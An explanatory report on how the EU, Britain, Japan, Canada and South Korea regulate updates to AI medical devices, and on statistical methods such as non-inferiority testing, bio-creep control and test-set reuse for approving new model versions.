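The EU postponed the main duties in a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, signed on 8 July 2026. Before that, the duties for AI in medical devices were due to start in August 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex gives a slow rollout of standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The dates that matter for medical devices are now:

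- **2 February 2025.** The bans on certain AI practices and the article on AI literacy took effect. Manufacturers and hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus has since reworded this duty, and it does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
- **1 and 2 August 2027.** The Commission must by then have published guidelines on fitting the AI Act into existing quality and risk management, and adopted rules that limit duties which device law already covers.
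- **28 January 2028.** Notified bodies for medical devices that want to assess high-risk AI must have applied for designation under the AI Act.
- **2 August 2028.** The rules that classify medical devices as high-risk, and the requirements and duties that follow, start to apply.
- **2 August 2030.** High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply, however old they are. This could matter for software sold to public hospitals.

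The Omnibus did not postpone Article 43 of the AI Act, which contains the rule on substantial modifications. But the article does not apply to any systems until the classification rules take effect in August 2028, so an update to the X-ray program today needs no conformity assessment under the Act.

An earlier date may apply to some products. Annex III of the Act is a separate list of high-risk uses, including triage of patients in emergency care, and its duties start on 2 December 2027. Under the Omnibus, a product covered by both routes follows the assessment procedure in device law, but it has no rule on which starting date applies. The X-ray program sorts films for a radiologist, so it probably falls outside the list. A manufacturer that marketed it for deciding which emergency patients to treat first would need legal advice well before 2028.

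Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on sale before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital in the Omnibus, this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. After such a change, the manufacturer must comply with all the rules for high-risk systems, including the conformity assessment.

This creates another test, "significant changes in design", alongside the ones in Article 3(23) and the device regulation. It also gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old model alone, even though device law requires them to act on poor performance. Suppose that in 2029 the X-ray program is missing more collapsed lungs because hospitals have changed their machines. Retraining it could make the whole AI Act apply, while leaving it unchanged would not.

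The planned limits on overlapping duties won't remove the mismatch over updates. The Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law gives equivalent protection, but not Articles 3(23) and 43(4), so a manufacturer will still have to apply both tests. The mismatch may shrink, because a change would have fewer ways to affect compliance if fewer requirements applied.

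There may also be too few assessors. If a notified body applies on the last permitted day, the authority will have about six months to process the application before the duties start.

### The proposed revision of the device regulation

During the negotiations on the Omnibus, the European Parliament proposed moving the medical device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B. Instead, the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the law for each kind of product. According to Taylor Wessing, the final agreement of May 2026 moved only machinery to Section B and left the medical device regulations in Section A.

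MedTech Europe (2026) had supported this approach from the beginning, arguing that it would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping standards high. The Omnibus defends the existing arrangement on the ground that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and so complements product law without duplicating it. That argument is reasonable for the requirements on data or human oversight, but weaker for changes, because both laws regulate the release of a new version.

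The question is still open because a second legislative proposal, which the Commission made on 16 December 2025 to simplify the Medical Device Regulation, raises it again. *Medical devices*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), lists among the proposal's contents an amendment to Annex I of the AI Act, which would move medical devices to Section B after all. The proposal also provides for predetermined change control plans that a manufacturer agrees with its notified body, which would fill the main gap in the present rules.

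If both parts became law, the mismatch would largely disappear, since device law alone would decide when an update needs review. The EU would also lose the direct effect of Article 43(4), its only explicit provision for medical AI that continues to learn, unless legislators wrote something similar into device law.

The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament's public health committee has adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those checks, but the warning may still be right. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*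 (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote in December. Negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states, come next. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that they could start at the end of the year, so a manufacturer planning an update for early 2027 has to work with the current regulation.

### International principles for planned changes

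Regulators outside the EU have moved closer to the American model, partly because some of them helped to develop it. In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published five joint principles for PCCPs:

1. **Focused and bounded.** The plan covers specific changes within the device's intended use, such as retraining the X-ray program for further fixed machines.
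2. **Risk-based.** The manufacturer designs and carries out the plan according to the risks, including the combined risk of several changes.
3. **Evidence-based.** Evidence shows that the benefits outweigh the risks before and after each change, and the methods of measurement suit the device.
4. **Transparent.** Users and others receive clear information about the planned changes, the data and the device's performance.
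5. **Total product lifecycle perspective.** The manufacturer ties the plan to its existing quality and risk management and keeps monitoring the device throughout its life.

The five principles are not binding. A plan could satisfy them all in general terms and still have no usable acceptance criterion, so the FDA's later guidance on the modification protocol matters more to engineers.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American, European, British, Japanese, Canadian and South Korean regulators, published a broader document, N88, in January 2025. It sets out ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices, several of which apply to updates. Developers should keep training and test data independent, test the device under clinically relevant conditions, and assess how well people and the AI perform together. The tenth principle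 is that manufacturers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. N88 does not include a method for approving changes in advance or a limit on how much performance may fall. It provides a shared vocabulary for regulators, but manufacturers still need a separate authorisation in each market.

### Britain's plans and the AI Airlock

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. In Great Britain, an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, assesses devices above the lowest class, and the manufacturer must tell it about substantial changes to the quality management system or the range of products. Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, so a notified body in the EU decides on updates to many products sold there.

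The MHRA set out its intentions in a 2022 roadmap for software and AI as medical devices. It called the work on adaptive models Project Ship of Theseus, after the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same once every plank has been replaced. The agency wants clearer rules on when a changed model counts as a new product, and it intends to provide for PCCPs. The joint principles of 2023 indicate what such a plan would look like, but they do not exempt a manufacturer from any requirement. A British PCCP can do that only once the law provides for it.

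The MHRA started the AI Airlock in 2024 to test difficult regulatory questions on real products. In this regulatory sandbox, companies, regulators and the NHS work through a problem together under supervision before the regulator settles its rules. The first round included a monitoring service from the company Newton's Tree, designed to detect drift in AI products across several hospitals.

In that case, the hospital has the films and the radiologists' final reports, so it is best placed to notice that the X-ray program has become worse. But only the manufacturer can retrain the model, and it may not see the hospital's data. Any British system of planned changes will have to settle who watches for the trigger and who must act on it. The Airlock is a good way to find such gaps in the rules, but it involved only a handful of products, and much of the work consisted of simulations and workshops,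 so it can't establish that monitoring would catch a harmful update in time.

### Japan's IDATEN scheme

Japan's scheme is called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice). A 2019 amendment to the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act added its legal basis, Article 23-2-10-2, which took effect for devices on 1 September 2020.

By default, the manufacturer of an approved device must apply for a "partial change" approval before it makes a significant modification. It can simply notify the authorities of a minor one. IDATEN adds a third possibility for significant changes that the manufacturer can plan:

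1. The manufacturer submits a change plan that describes the intended improvements, how it will test them and what results it expects.
2. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency reviews the plan, and the health ministry confirms it.
3. The manufacturer develops the new version and checks it by the methods in the plan.
4. If the results agree with the plan, the manufacturer notifies the authorities and can then introduce the change without a partial change approval. If they don't, it has to use the ordinary procedure.

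The scheme covers all kinds of devices, so a manufacturer could use it to add implant sizes as well as to retrain a model.

Steps 1 to 3 closely resemble an American PCCP. The important difference is the notification in step 4, through which the Japanese authorities, unlike the American ones, learn of each planned change before it reaches patients. They don't repeat the full review, but they know which version should be in use and could count how often manufacturers use their plans.

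The notification also makes IDATEN a poor fit for continuous learning, because the manufacturer of a model that changes every night can't check the result and notify a ministry before each change takes effect. A plan could in theory set limits within which the model may change, but the scheme is better suited to separate versions.

Few confirmed plans appear to be publicly documented, so it is hard to say whether IDATEN has made updates faster or safer. Japan's six years of experience show little more than that a regulator can operate such a scheme.

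### Canada and South Korea

Health Canada published its guidance on machine learning devices in February 2025. A manufacturer normally has to apply for a licence amendment before it makes a significant change to a device in Class III or IV, Canada's two highest risk classes. If Health Canada has authorised a PCCP with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying. The plan has much the same three parts as an American one, so a manufacturer could reuse most of its American plan. However, Health Canada reviews the plan separately and may accept less or more than the American regulator does.

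South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act, a separate law in force since 24 January 2025, allows the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety to set rules for software devices apart from those for conventional equipment. The ministry can therefore adapt its rules on software changes without rewriting the requirements for syringes and hip implants. However, a company that sells a scanner with built-in AI may have trouble with the boundary between the two sets of rules.

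### The scanner update in three systems

Suppose that the hospital with the new X-ray machines is in Europe, Britain or Japan, and that version 1.1 has passed every test.

In the EU, the manufacturer first checks its contract with the notified body. The new version affects the program's performance and extends the list of permitted machines, so the manufacturer will probably have to report the change. The notified body examines the same kind of evidence that an American plan requires, including the comparison with version 1.0, but only after the manufacturer has produced the results. If the notified body is satisfied, the manufacturer updates the technical documentation and releases version 1.1. How long this takes depends partly on how busy the notified body is.

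If the same update came in 2029, the manufacturer would also have to consider the AI Act. Version 1.0 was on sale before August 2028 and is covered by the grace period, but retraining for new machines may well be a significant change in design, in which case version 1.1 would need a full assessment under the Act. The manufacturer should use that assessment to describe further retraining of the same kind, so that versions 1.2 and 1.3 do not count as substantial modifications. It would still have to deal with the notified body under device law for each update.

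If the manufacturer sells the program in Britain under the CE mark, the European notified body's decision on the update applies there too. If it sells under a British certificate, it takes the change to its approved body. In either case, an English hospital would also revise its own clinical safety case before installing version 1.1.

In Japan, the procedure depends on whether the manufacturer had a change plan confirmed beforehand. If the plan covers fixed digital machines of this type and version 1.1 meets its criteria, the manufacturer notifies the authorities and releases the update. Without a plan, the manufacturer applies for a partial change approval, and the hospital waits until it is granted. Extending the program to mobile machines in intensive care would need the ordinary procedure unless the plan specifically covered those patients and films.

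The table compares the systems.

| System | What triggers a review | Who reviews the change | What an advance plan can cover | Continuously learning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU device regulation | A change that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use; for classes IIa and IIb, largely what the contract specifies | Notified body | No formal plan at present; the proposed revision would introduce one | No explicit provision |
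| EU AI Act, for devices from 2 August 2028 | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended use | Usually the notified body | Changes described in the technical documentation at the initial assessment | Allowed in principle if the provider determined the changes in advance |
| Great Britain | A substantial change to the quality management system or product range | Approved body, or an EU notified body for CE-marked devices | The MHRA intends to provide for PCCPs | No settled rule; part of the MHRA's work on adaptive models |
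| Japan | A significant change to an approved device | Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, for the health ministry | Planned improvements of any kind of device, with notification of each change | Difficult to combine with notification before each change |
| Canada | A significant change to a class III or IV device | Health Canada | Changes in a PCCP authorised with the device | Any change would have to stay within the authorised plan |

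## Testing whether a new version may replace the old one

Regulators in all these systems expect the manufacturer to show that a new version is good enough to replace the current one, but they mostly leave the statistics to the manufacturer. The sample plan for the X-ray program allows version 1.1's sensitivity to be at most 0.05 lower than version 1.0's, after accounting for statistical uncertainty. Whether a worse model passes depends on how the manufacturer accounts for that uncertainty, how many films the test uses and how many times the manufacturer may try again.

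### The non-inferiority test

No finite test can prove that two versions are equally sensitive. It can show that the new version isn't worse by more than a chosen amount, the non-inferiority margin. If p₀ is the true sensitivity of the old version, p₁ that of the new version and M the margin, the test compares two hypotheses:

- **Null hypothesis:** p₁ − p₀ ≤ −M. The new version is worse by at least the margin.
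- **Alternative hypothesis:** p₁ − p₀ > −M. Any loss is smaller than the margin.

The manufacturer assumes the null hypothesis and releases the new version only if it can reject that hypothesis. To test this, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for p₁ − p₀ and checks that the lower end is above −M. An unacceptable version then passes at most about 2.5% of the time, which is the one-sided error rate.

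The margin is a clinical choice. The example hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a month, so a margin of 0.05 allows up to one more miss a month. Because 5% of unflagged films wait more than four hours, one more miss a month would add one dangerous delay every 20 months on average.

If each version reads a separate set of films, the number of films with a collapsed lung that each version needs is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀ + M)²

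Here z₁ is 1.96 for a one-sided error of 2.5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, so a version as good as the manufacturer expects has an 80% chance of passing. If both versions have a sensitivity of 0.90 and the margin is 0.05, n is 7.85 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0025, or about 565. The test needs two sets of 565 such films, and the example hospital would need more than two years to collect one set.

The number changes a great deal with the margin and with how good the new version really is:

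| True sensitivity of the old version | True sensitivity of the new version | Margin | Positive films per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 262 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 565 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 1,706 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3,532 |

### Running both versions on the same films

The manufacturer can save most of these films by running both versions on the same ones. In such a paired design, a film that both versions flag, or that both miss, doesn't affect the difference between them. What matters is d, the share of positive films that exactly one version flags. For two equally sensitive versions, the formula becomes

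n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d ÷ M²

If the versions disagree on 6% of positive films, the manufacturer needs about 188 positive films in total, compared with 1,130 in the unpaired design. Even if their errors were unrelated, so that they disagreed on 18%, 565 films would be enough to test both. Successive versions usually share much of their training data and so tend to miss the same films, which makes the saving larger.

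The manufacturer has to estimate d before the test. If it collects 188 films and the versions disagree on 10% of them, an equally good version has only about a 58% chance of passing. The 400 positive films in the sample plan are safer, because they give such a version at least an 80% chance of passing if the versions disagree on no more than about 13% of films.

Pairing can also save experts' time. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, cites a method in which experts label only the cases where the old and new models disagree. For the X-ray program, those labels would show which version found more collapsed lungs, but the manufacturer would still need the total number of positive films to calculate each version's sensitivity.

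### Failing to find harm

A manufacturer might instead release every version that a test doesn't show to be significantly worse. This reverses the burden of proof and rewards poor evidence, because a very small test rarely shows a significant difference.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two tests in an example where the new model's true score is 0.20 lower than the old one's, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error of the measured difference is 0.10. The test for significant harm releases this model 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test at 5% error releases it 0.08% of the time. With a loss of 0.20, the X-ray program would miss six collapsed lungs a month instead of two.

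### Small losses that add up

A non-inferiority test is designed to accept losses smaller than its margin. If a new version's true sensitivity is 0.02 lower than its predecessor's, a test with 400 positive films and 6% disagreement between the versions will pass it about 69% of the time. A larger test would pass it more often, because a loss of 0.02 is within the margin.

If each of ten updates is 0.02 less sensitive than its predecessor, sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.70 even though every release met its criterion. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each trial compares a new drug with the latest one to pass, so the standard falls over time.

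The sample plan prevents this by also comparing each version with version 1.0. Comparing only with the original could miss a drop from the previous version. If version 1.4 raised sensitivity to 0.96, version 1.5 could fall to 0.87 and still be within 0.05 of the original.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several policies for approving a long series of updates. Apart from approving everything or nothing, the policies were:

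- **Last version:** compare each candidate only with the most recently approved version.
- **Original:** compare each candidate only with the first version.
- **Bad approval count:** compare each candidate with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds.
- **Bad approval and benchmark ratios:** do the same, but allow more room for error after a version proves clearly better than earlier ones.

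A candidate was acceptable if it lost no more than 0.05 in sensitivity or specificity and improved at least one of them. In one simulation, each proposal worsened one measure by 0.025 and improved the other by 0.0125, and the two measures switched roles each time. Each trade looked reasonable, but after two steps both measures had fallen by 0.0125. In another simulation, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. In a third, the developer retrained the model on a growing set of data. The table gives average sensitivities over 50 runs.

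| Policy | Steady decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Growing data: final | Growing data: average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 0.711 | 0.958 | 0.922 |
| Last version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.956 | 0.840 |
| Original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.958 | 0.845 |
| Bad approval count | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.952 | 0.825 |
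| Bad approval and benchmark ratios | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.825 |

Comparing each new version only with the last one allowed bio-creep, and comparing it only with the original let the model lose much of what it had gained. The two strictest policies avoided both problems but were slower to approve good updates. With growing data, they ended almost level with a policy of approving every update, but their average sensitivity over the period was about 0.10 lower. If the first model is poor and retraining reliably improves it, this delay could harm more patients than an occasional bad update.

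These policies guarantee their error rates only if patients and data stay much the same. This is a serious limitation, since a change in patients or equipment is one of the main reasons to retrain. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the versions change frequently over time, the bad approval count policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) therefore looks for policies that tolerate such shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

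### Trading sensitivity for specificity

The same margin can have very different consequences for sensitivity and specificity. At the example hospital, a loss of 0.05 in sensitivity causes one more missed collapsed lung a month, while the same loss in specificity causes 49 more false alarms. A manufacturer can also trade sensitivity for specificity, or the reverse, by moving the alarm threshold without improving the model.

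The hospital should therefore set a separate margin for each measure and decide before the test which trade-offs it would accept. The retrained model described earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, should fail if the specificity margin is 0.05, even though it misses half as many collapsed lungs as version 1.0. If the hospital would prefer that model, the margin is wrong, and the hospital should find that out before anyone has seen the results.

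A tight margin for specificity is fairly easy to test because films without a collapsed lung are plentiful. If two equally specific versions disagree on 6% of these films, a paired test with a margin of 0.02 needs about 1,180 of them. The example hospital takes that many in five or six weeks.

### Losses in particular groups of patients

Overall sensitivity can stay the same while sensitivity falls in one group. Suppose the test set contains 200 women and 200 men with a collapsed lung. Version 1.0 detects it in 180 women and 180 men, and version 1.1 detects it in 170 women and 190 men. Overall sensitivity is still 0.90, but for women it has fallen to 0.85. Version 1.1 would still meet the sample plan's requirement of at least 0.80 in each group, because that requirement is a fixed minimum and doesn't depend on the old version's results.

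A stricter plan would require non-inferiority in every group. Zhang and colleagues explain that the manufacturer then doesn't need a lower error rate for each group, because a version that is unacceptable in women can be released only if it passes the test in women, which happens at most 2.5% of the time however many other groups there are.

The opposite approach is to release a model unless a test finds significant harm in some group. This becomes more likely to miss harm as groups are added, because the usual correction for multiple tests makes harm harder to prove. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model with a loss just beyond the non-inferiority margin in one of 32 groups, with 512 cases in each group. The model passed the test for harm in 99.7% of simulations and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%.

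Good versions often fail a test that requires them to pass in every group. If a version has an 80% chance of passing in each group and the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing in both of two groups and only a 33% chance of passing in all of five. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and treated each digit as a group. With only 35 to 37 test cases per digit, every candidate failed, including those from a run in which further training had raised average accuracy.

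The manufacturer of the X-ray program should therefore choose in advance a few patient groups in which there is reason to expect a difference, and collect enough films from each. It may never have enough films from very rare groups, and the best it can do for them may be to set a fixed minimum level of performance and monitor the program closely.

### How repeated testing wears out a test set

The more unacceptable versions a manufacturer tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by mistake, even when each version is tested on new films. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each has a 2.5% chance, it is still 40%.

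Reusing the same films adds to the problem because developers adapt to the results. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a paper with several FDA co-authors, simulates a developer who makes 50 changes to a model that is already the best possible, so every change makes it worse. The developer tests each change on the same 100 cases, learns only whether it passed, and after each pass pushes the model further in the same direction.

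A simple rule that tested every change at a 10% error rate approved at least one inferior version in 75% of the 400 runs. By the end, the area under the curve had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. Real developers seldom try to exploit a test set like this, but they may do something similar without noticing if they keep whichever changes happen to score well. IMVARIA's second use of the same 300 patients for Fibresolve carries much less risk, because it tested a single new version.

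The best remedy is to collect fresh test data for each version. Where that is too expensive, the manufacturer can at least choose the best candidate on one set of data and test it on another. Sunaryono measured what happens when developers skip this separation and accept any candidate whose score improves on the data used to choose it. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on new data. Among updates with apparent gains of half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were no better.

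Sunaryono's alternative, BRIDGE, divides the data into three parts. It chooses a candidate using two parts, tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. It accepts an update only if the lower confidence bound on the gain exceeds a margin. BRIDGE reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection. In 12 medical tasks the share fell from 20% to zero, but the tasks came from only six sources, too few to establish that the reduction holds for medical data in general.

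A manufacturer that must reuse a test set can limit both the information released from each test and the error allowed. The method of Feng, Pennello and colleagues releases only a pass or a fail and sets a total error budget for the whole series. Its simplest version is very strict because it divides that budget equally among all the comparisons that could arise. With 15 tests and a developer who reacts to each result, there are 32,767 possible comparisons.

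Their improved methods pass an approved version's share of the budget on to later tests and account for the similarity between versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial changes, the simple method approved two updates on average and the best method 5.5. The final area under the curve was 0.75 with the simple method and 0.80 with the best. To use the best method, developers must specify in advance how they would normally update the model, which a manufacturer with a PCCP has largely done already. Because feedback is limited, developers learn very little from a failure and need separate data to find out what went wrong.

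### Learning, potential and retention

Fresh test data make it harder to compare results over time, because a score can change when either the model or the data changes. Burgon and colleagues separate these effects with two measures, which they use alongside retention. If S(model, data) is a model's score on a test set,

learning = S(new model, new data) − S(old model, new data)

potential = S(old model, old data) − S(old model, new data)

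Learning measures how much the update improved the model on current patients. Potential measures how much worse the old model performs on the new data than on the old data, and so how much performance there is to recover. The change in the reported score equals learning minus potential.

Suppose version 1.0 of the X-ray program has a sensitivity of 0.90 on films from the old machines and 0.80 on films from the new ones, and version 1.1 reaches 0.88 on the new films. Potential is 0.10 and learning is 0.08, so the update recovered most of the sensitivity lost on the new films, even though the reported figure fell from 0.90 to 0.88. If version 1.1 scores only 0.84 on the old films, retention is 0.84. This lower score matters a great deal to a hospital that still uses its old machines and little to one that has scrapped them.

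When retention is calculated over several earlier test sets, older sets count for less. In the published experiments, a set's weight was multiplied by e⁻⁰·⁵ (about 0.61) for each round further back. A manufacturer can choose another factor if data go out of date faster or more slowly.

Burgon and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the patients changed more quickly than in the two described earlier, with new populations arriving in the first and third rounds of retraining. Potential and learning rose sharply in those rounds and fell in the others. The score was highest in the second round, when potential was lowest, which suggests that easier test data raised the score more than the update did. In the third round, the score fell while retention rose.

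The measures depend on the manufacturer having kept every old version and test set, and on each set representing its patients well. They help explain a result, but they don't set a pass mark or control the chance of a wrong decision. Repeatedly using old test sets to measure retention also brings back the problem of new versions being adapted to those sets.

### Continual validation

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) offers a much stronger guarantee but also requires much stronger assumptions. Its method, continual validation, limits the chance of ever releasing an unacceptable version, even if updates continue indefinitely and each one depends on earlier results.

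They designed it for AI programs that analyse studies and decide, for example, whether a new drug product delivers its active substance to the body like an existing one. The error they want to control is a false claim that it does. For each update, the method works as follows:

1. Freeze the new version.
2. Simulate fresh studies in which the two products are not equivalent, under many different conditions such as sample size and dropout.
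3. Run the new version on these studies and calculate an upper confidence bound on its rate of false claims under each condition.
4. Release it only if every bound is at most 0.0452, slightly below the target of 0.05.

Each confidence bound can be wrong, so the method limits the total risk of error to 0.5% over the product's lifetime. It reserves 0.1% for the standard analysis with which it compares each version. It divides the remaining 0.4% among the updates, giving update number r a share proportional to 1/r², so the first update gets about 0.24% and the tenth about 0.0024%. These shares never add up to more than 0.4%, so the total risk stays within 0.5% however many updates there are.

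Sun and colleagues had a language model propose ten successive updates in each of 20 runs. Without validation, the rate of false claims about drug products reached 0.098. Testing every update on the same fixed set of simulated studies approved versions with error rates above 0.05 in 20% of the runs. Continual validation approved no such versions, and the final versions had 82% of the statistical power of an ideal procedure that knew each version's error rate. In a second application, which involved decisions about launching features in a shopping app, the error rate reached 0.183 without validation and at most 0.044 with it. The fixed set of studies also worked well there, because it happened to cover the conditions under which the bad updates failed.

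The guarantee holds only if the data resemble the simulated data, the versions stay frozen while in use, and they cannot distinguish a simulated study from a real one. The researchers tested 690 conditions outside the simulations for drug products, and the error rate exceeded 0.05 in 24 of them, by at most 0.008.

Statisticians can simulate drug concentrations fairly realistically, but nobody can yet specify the full range of chest X-rays a hospital will produce, so a manufacturer of diagnostic software would need new real films, which are limited. The shrinking error budget could still be useful. If the manufacturer of the X-ray program spread a total error of 2.5% over all future updates this way, a paired test with 6% disagreement would need about 217 positive films for the first update and 476 for the tenth. This is demanding but possible if the manufacturer pools films from many hospitals.

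### Release decisions in AEGIS

The methods so far give a pass or a fail. AEGIS, the decision procedure that Afdideh and colleagues tested on sepsis prediction, has four possible decisions about a new version. It works through the checks in order and stops at the first that applies. A separate alarm concerns the version already in use. The sepsis test used these rules:

| Output | When AEGIS gives it |
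|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65, or another safety measure is below its floor |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66 or specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723 |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or a combined score for qualities such as fairness is too low |
| Approve | None of the above applies |
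| Alarm | The version in use performs too poorly on the latest patients, or more than 90% of the inputs have shifted |

AEGIS approved eight of the 11 versions, approved one conditionally, sent one to clinical review and rejected the one that corrupted data had ruined. A rule with only the safety floor would have caught that ruined version but missed the one whose sensitivity fell to 0.702 after records from another site were mixed in.

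Two approvals are harder to defend. AEGIS approved the next version even though its sensitivity, 0.697, was lower than that of the version it had just sent to review. The alarm about the version in use had gone off, and when that happens the procedure defers the comparison with the first version. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk in use strengthens the case for a replacement, but that is true only if the replacement performs better on the new patients. AEGIS then approved a version with a specificity of 0.856, compared with 0.933 for the first version, because the comparison between them covered only sensitivity. A similar fall in the X-ray program would cause about 75 more false alarms a month.

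The sepsis test also compared age and sex groups. Sensitivity differed by up to 0.12 between groups, but these differences did not breach any fairness limit or change any decision.

In a second test, AEGIS evaluated 12 successive versions of a program that outlines brain tumours on scans. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two outlines overlap and is 1 for a perfect match. To be approved, a version had to score at least 0.676 and no lower than the last approved version. AEGIS rejected the first two versions, approved the next five as the score rose from 0.690 to 0.742, and rejected the last five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

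These last five versions are an example of bio-creep on real patient data. The researchers tested a tolerance that let each version score slightly below the last approved one, and the decisions stayed the same up to a tolerance of about 0.019. Above that, AEGIS approved the first of the five, the standard dropped to that version's score, and the other four passed in turn. The score would have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698, though no single drop exceeded the tolerance.

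AEGIS compared measured scores without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. When Afdideh and colleagues resampled the sepsis test patients, the version sent to clinical review received the same decision in only 59% of the resamples. They recommend non-inferiority tests based on confidence intervals when a product has fewer than about 500 test cases. Both tests of AEGIS also reused one fixed test set in every round, which carries risks. The researchers chose the thresholds for illustration, so the results show that the rules work as written but don't show that the thresholds are right for a hospital.

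### What tests on stored films cannot show

All these methods measure a model's output on stored cases, so they don't show how clinicians respond to it. For example, the retrained model with a sensitivity of 0.95 halves the expected number of dangerous delays from 0.10 to 0.05 a month. But it raises more false alarms, and radiologists may start to take flags less seriously. If 1% of the 19 patients with flagged collapsed lungs then waited more than four hours, the expected number of dangerous delays would rise to 0.24 a month, which is worse than with version 1.0 and above the agreed limit of 0.2.

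Clinicians' reactions can also change the data. Chakraborty (2026) points out in *Beyond P-Values* that a single test before release misses this kind of feedback. If radiologists trust the program and look less carefully at unflagged films, they may overlook the same collapsed lungs that it missed. Their reports would then make the program seem more accurate than it is, and a manufacturer that used those reports as labels would train the next version on their errors.

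Developers of devices that produce text may use a large language model to judge which candidate is best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that a change chosen this way go through an independent clinical evaluation under the PCCP, since a model's scores from the judge can improve without the model becoming more useful to patients.

A reader study, in which radiologists read the same films with each version, can show whether the new flags change their decisions. But radiologists who know they are in a study and have no queue of waiting patients may not behave as they would on a busy night shift. Shadow deployment can test version 1.1 on live films, but nobody sees its flags, so only a staged release can show whether patients with a collapsed lung get their films read sooner.

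## Version control from training data to the installed device

Version control means recording what each version consists of, so that people can check whether the installed version is the tested one. For example, if a hospital installs version 1.1 with a different alarm threshold from the one in the test report, it is using an untested program on its patients, even though the screen still shows "version 1.1".

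### What makes up a version

For the X-ray program, the manufacturer would have to record:

- the training data, as a fixed snapshot of the films and their labels
- the training code and its settings
- the random seeds, which are starting numbers that determine, for example, the order in which the model sees the films
- the weights, as engineers call most of a model's parameters
- the software that prepares each film for the model
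- the alarm threshold
- the software libraries, operating system and drivers
- the type of processor
- the site settings, such as which machines send films to the program

The training data, training code and seeds explain where the weights came from but have no further effect once training ends. The other items affect how the program handles every film, so the hospital needs to know them to predict how the program will behave. The manufacturer needs the whole list to trace a fault or train the next version.

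Tuberculosis screening shows how much a threshold matters. Lunit's INSIGHT CXR gives each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 1, and people whose score is above a threshold have their sputum tested. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions on X-rays from 2,708 people in Vietnam, 280 of whom had tested positive for tuberculosis.

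| Version | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.0.0 | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| 3.9.0.1 | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| 3.9.0.1 | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

The last two rows come from the same weights. A screening programme that installed the new version and kept its old cut-off would test 570 more people to find 17 more cases. With the cut-off adjusted, the new version's results did not differ significantly from the old one's.

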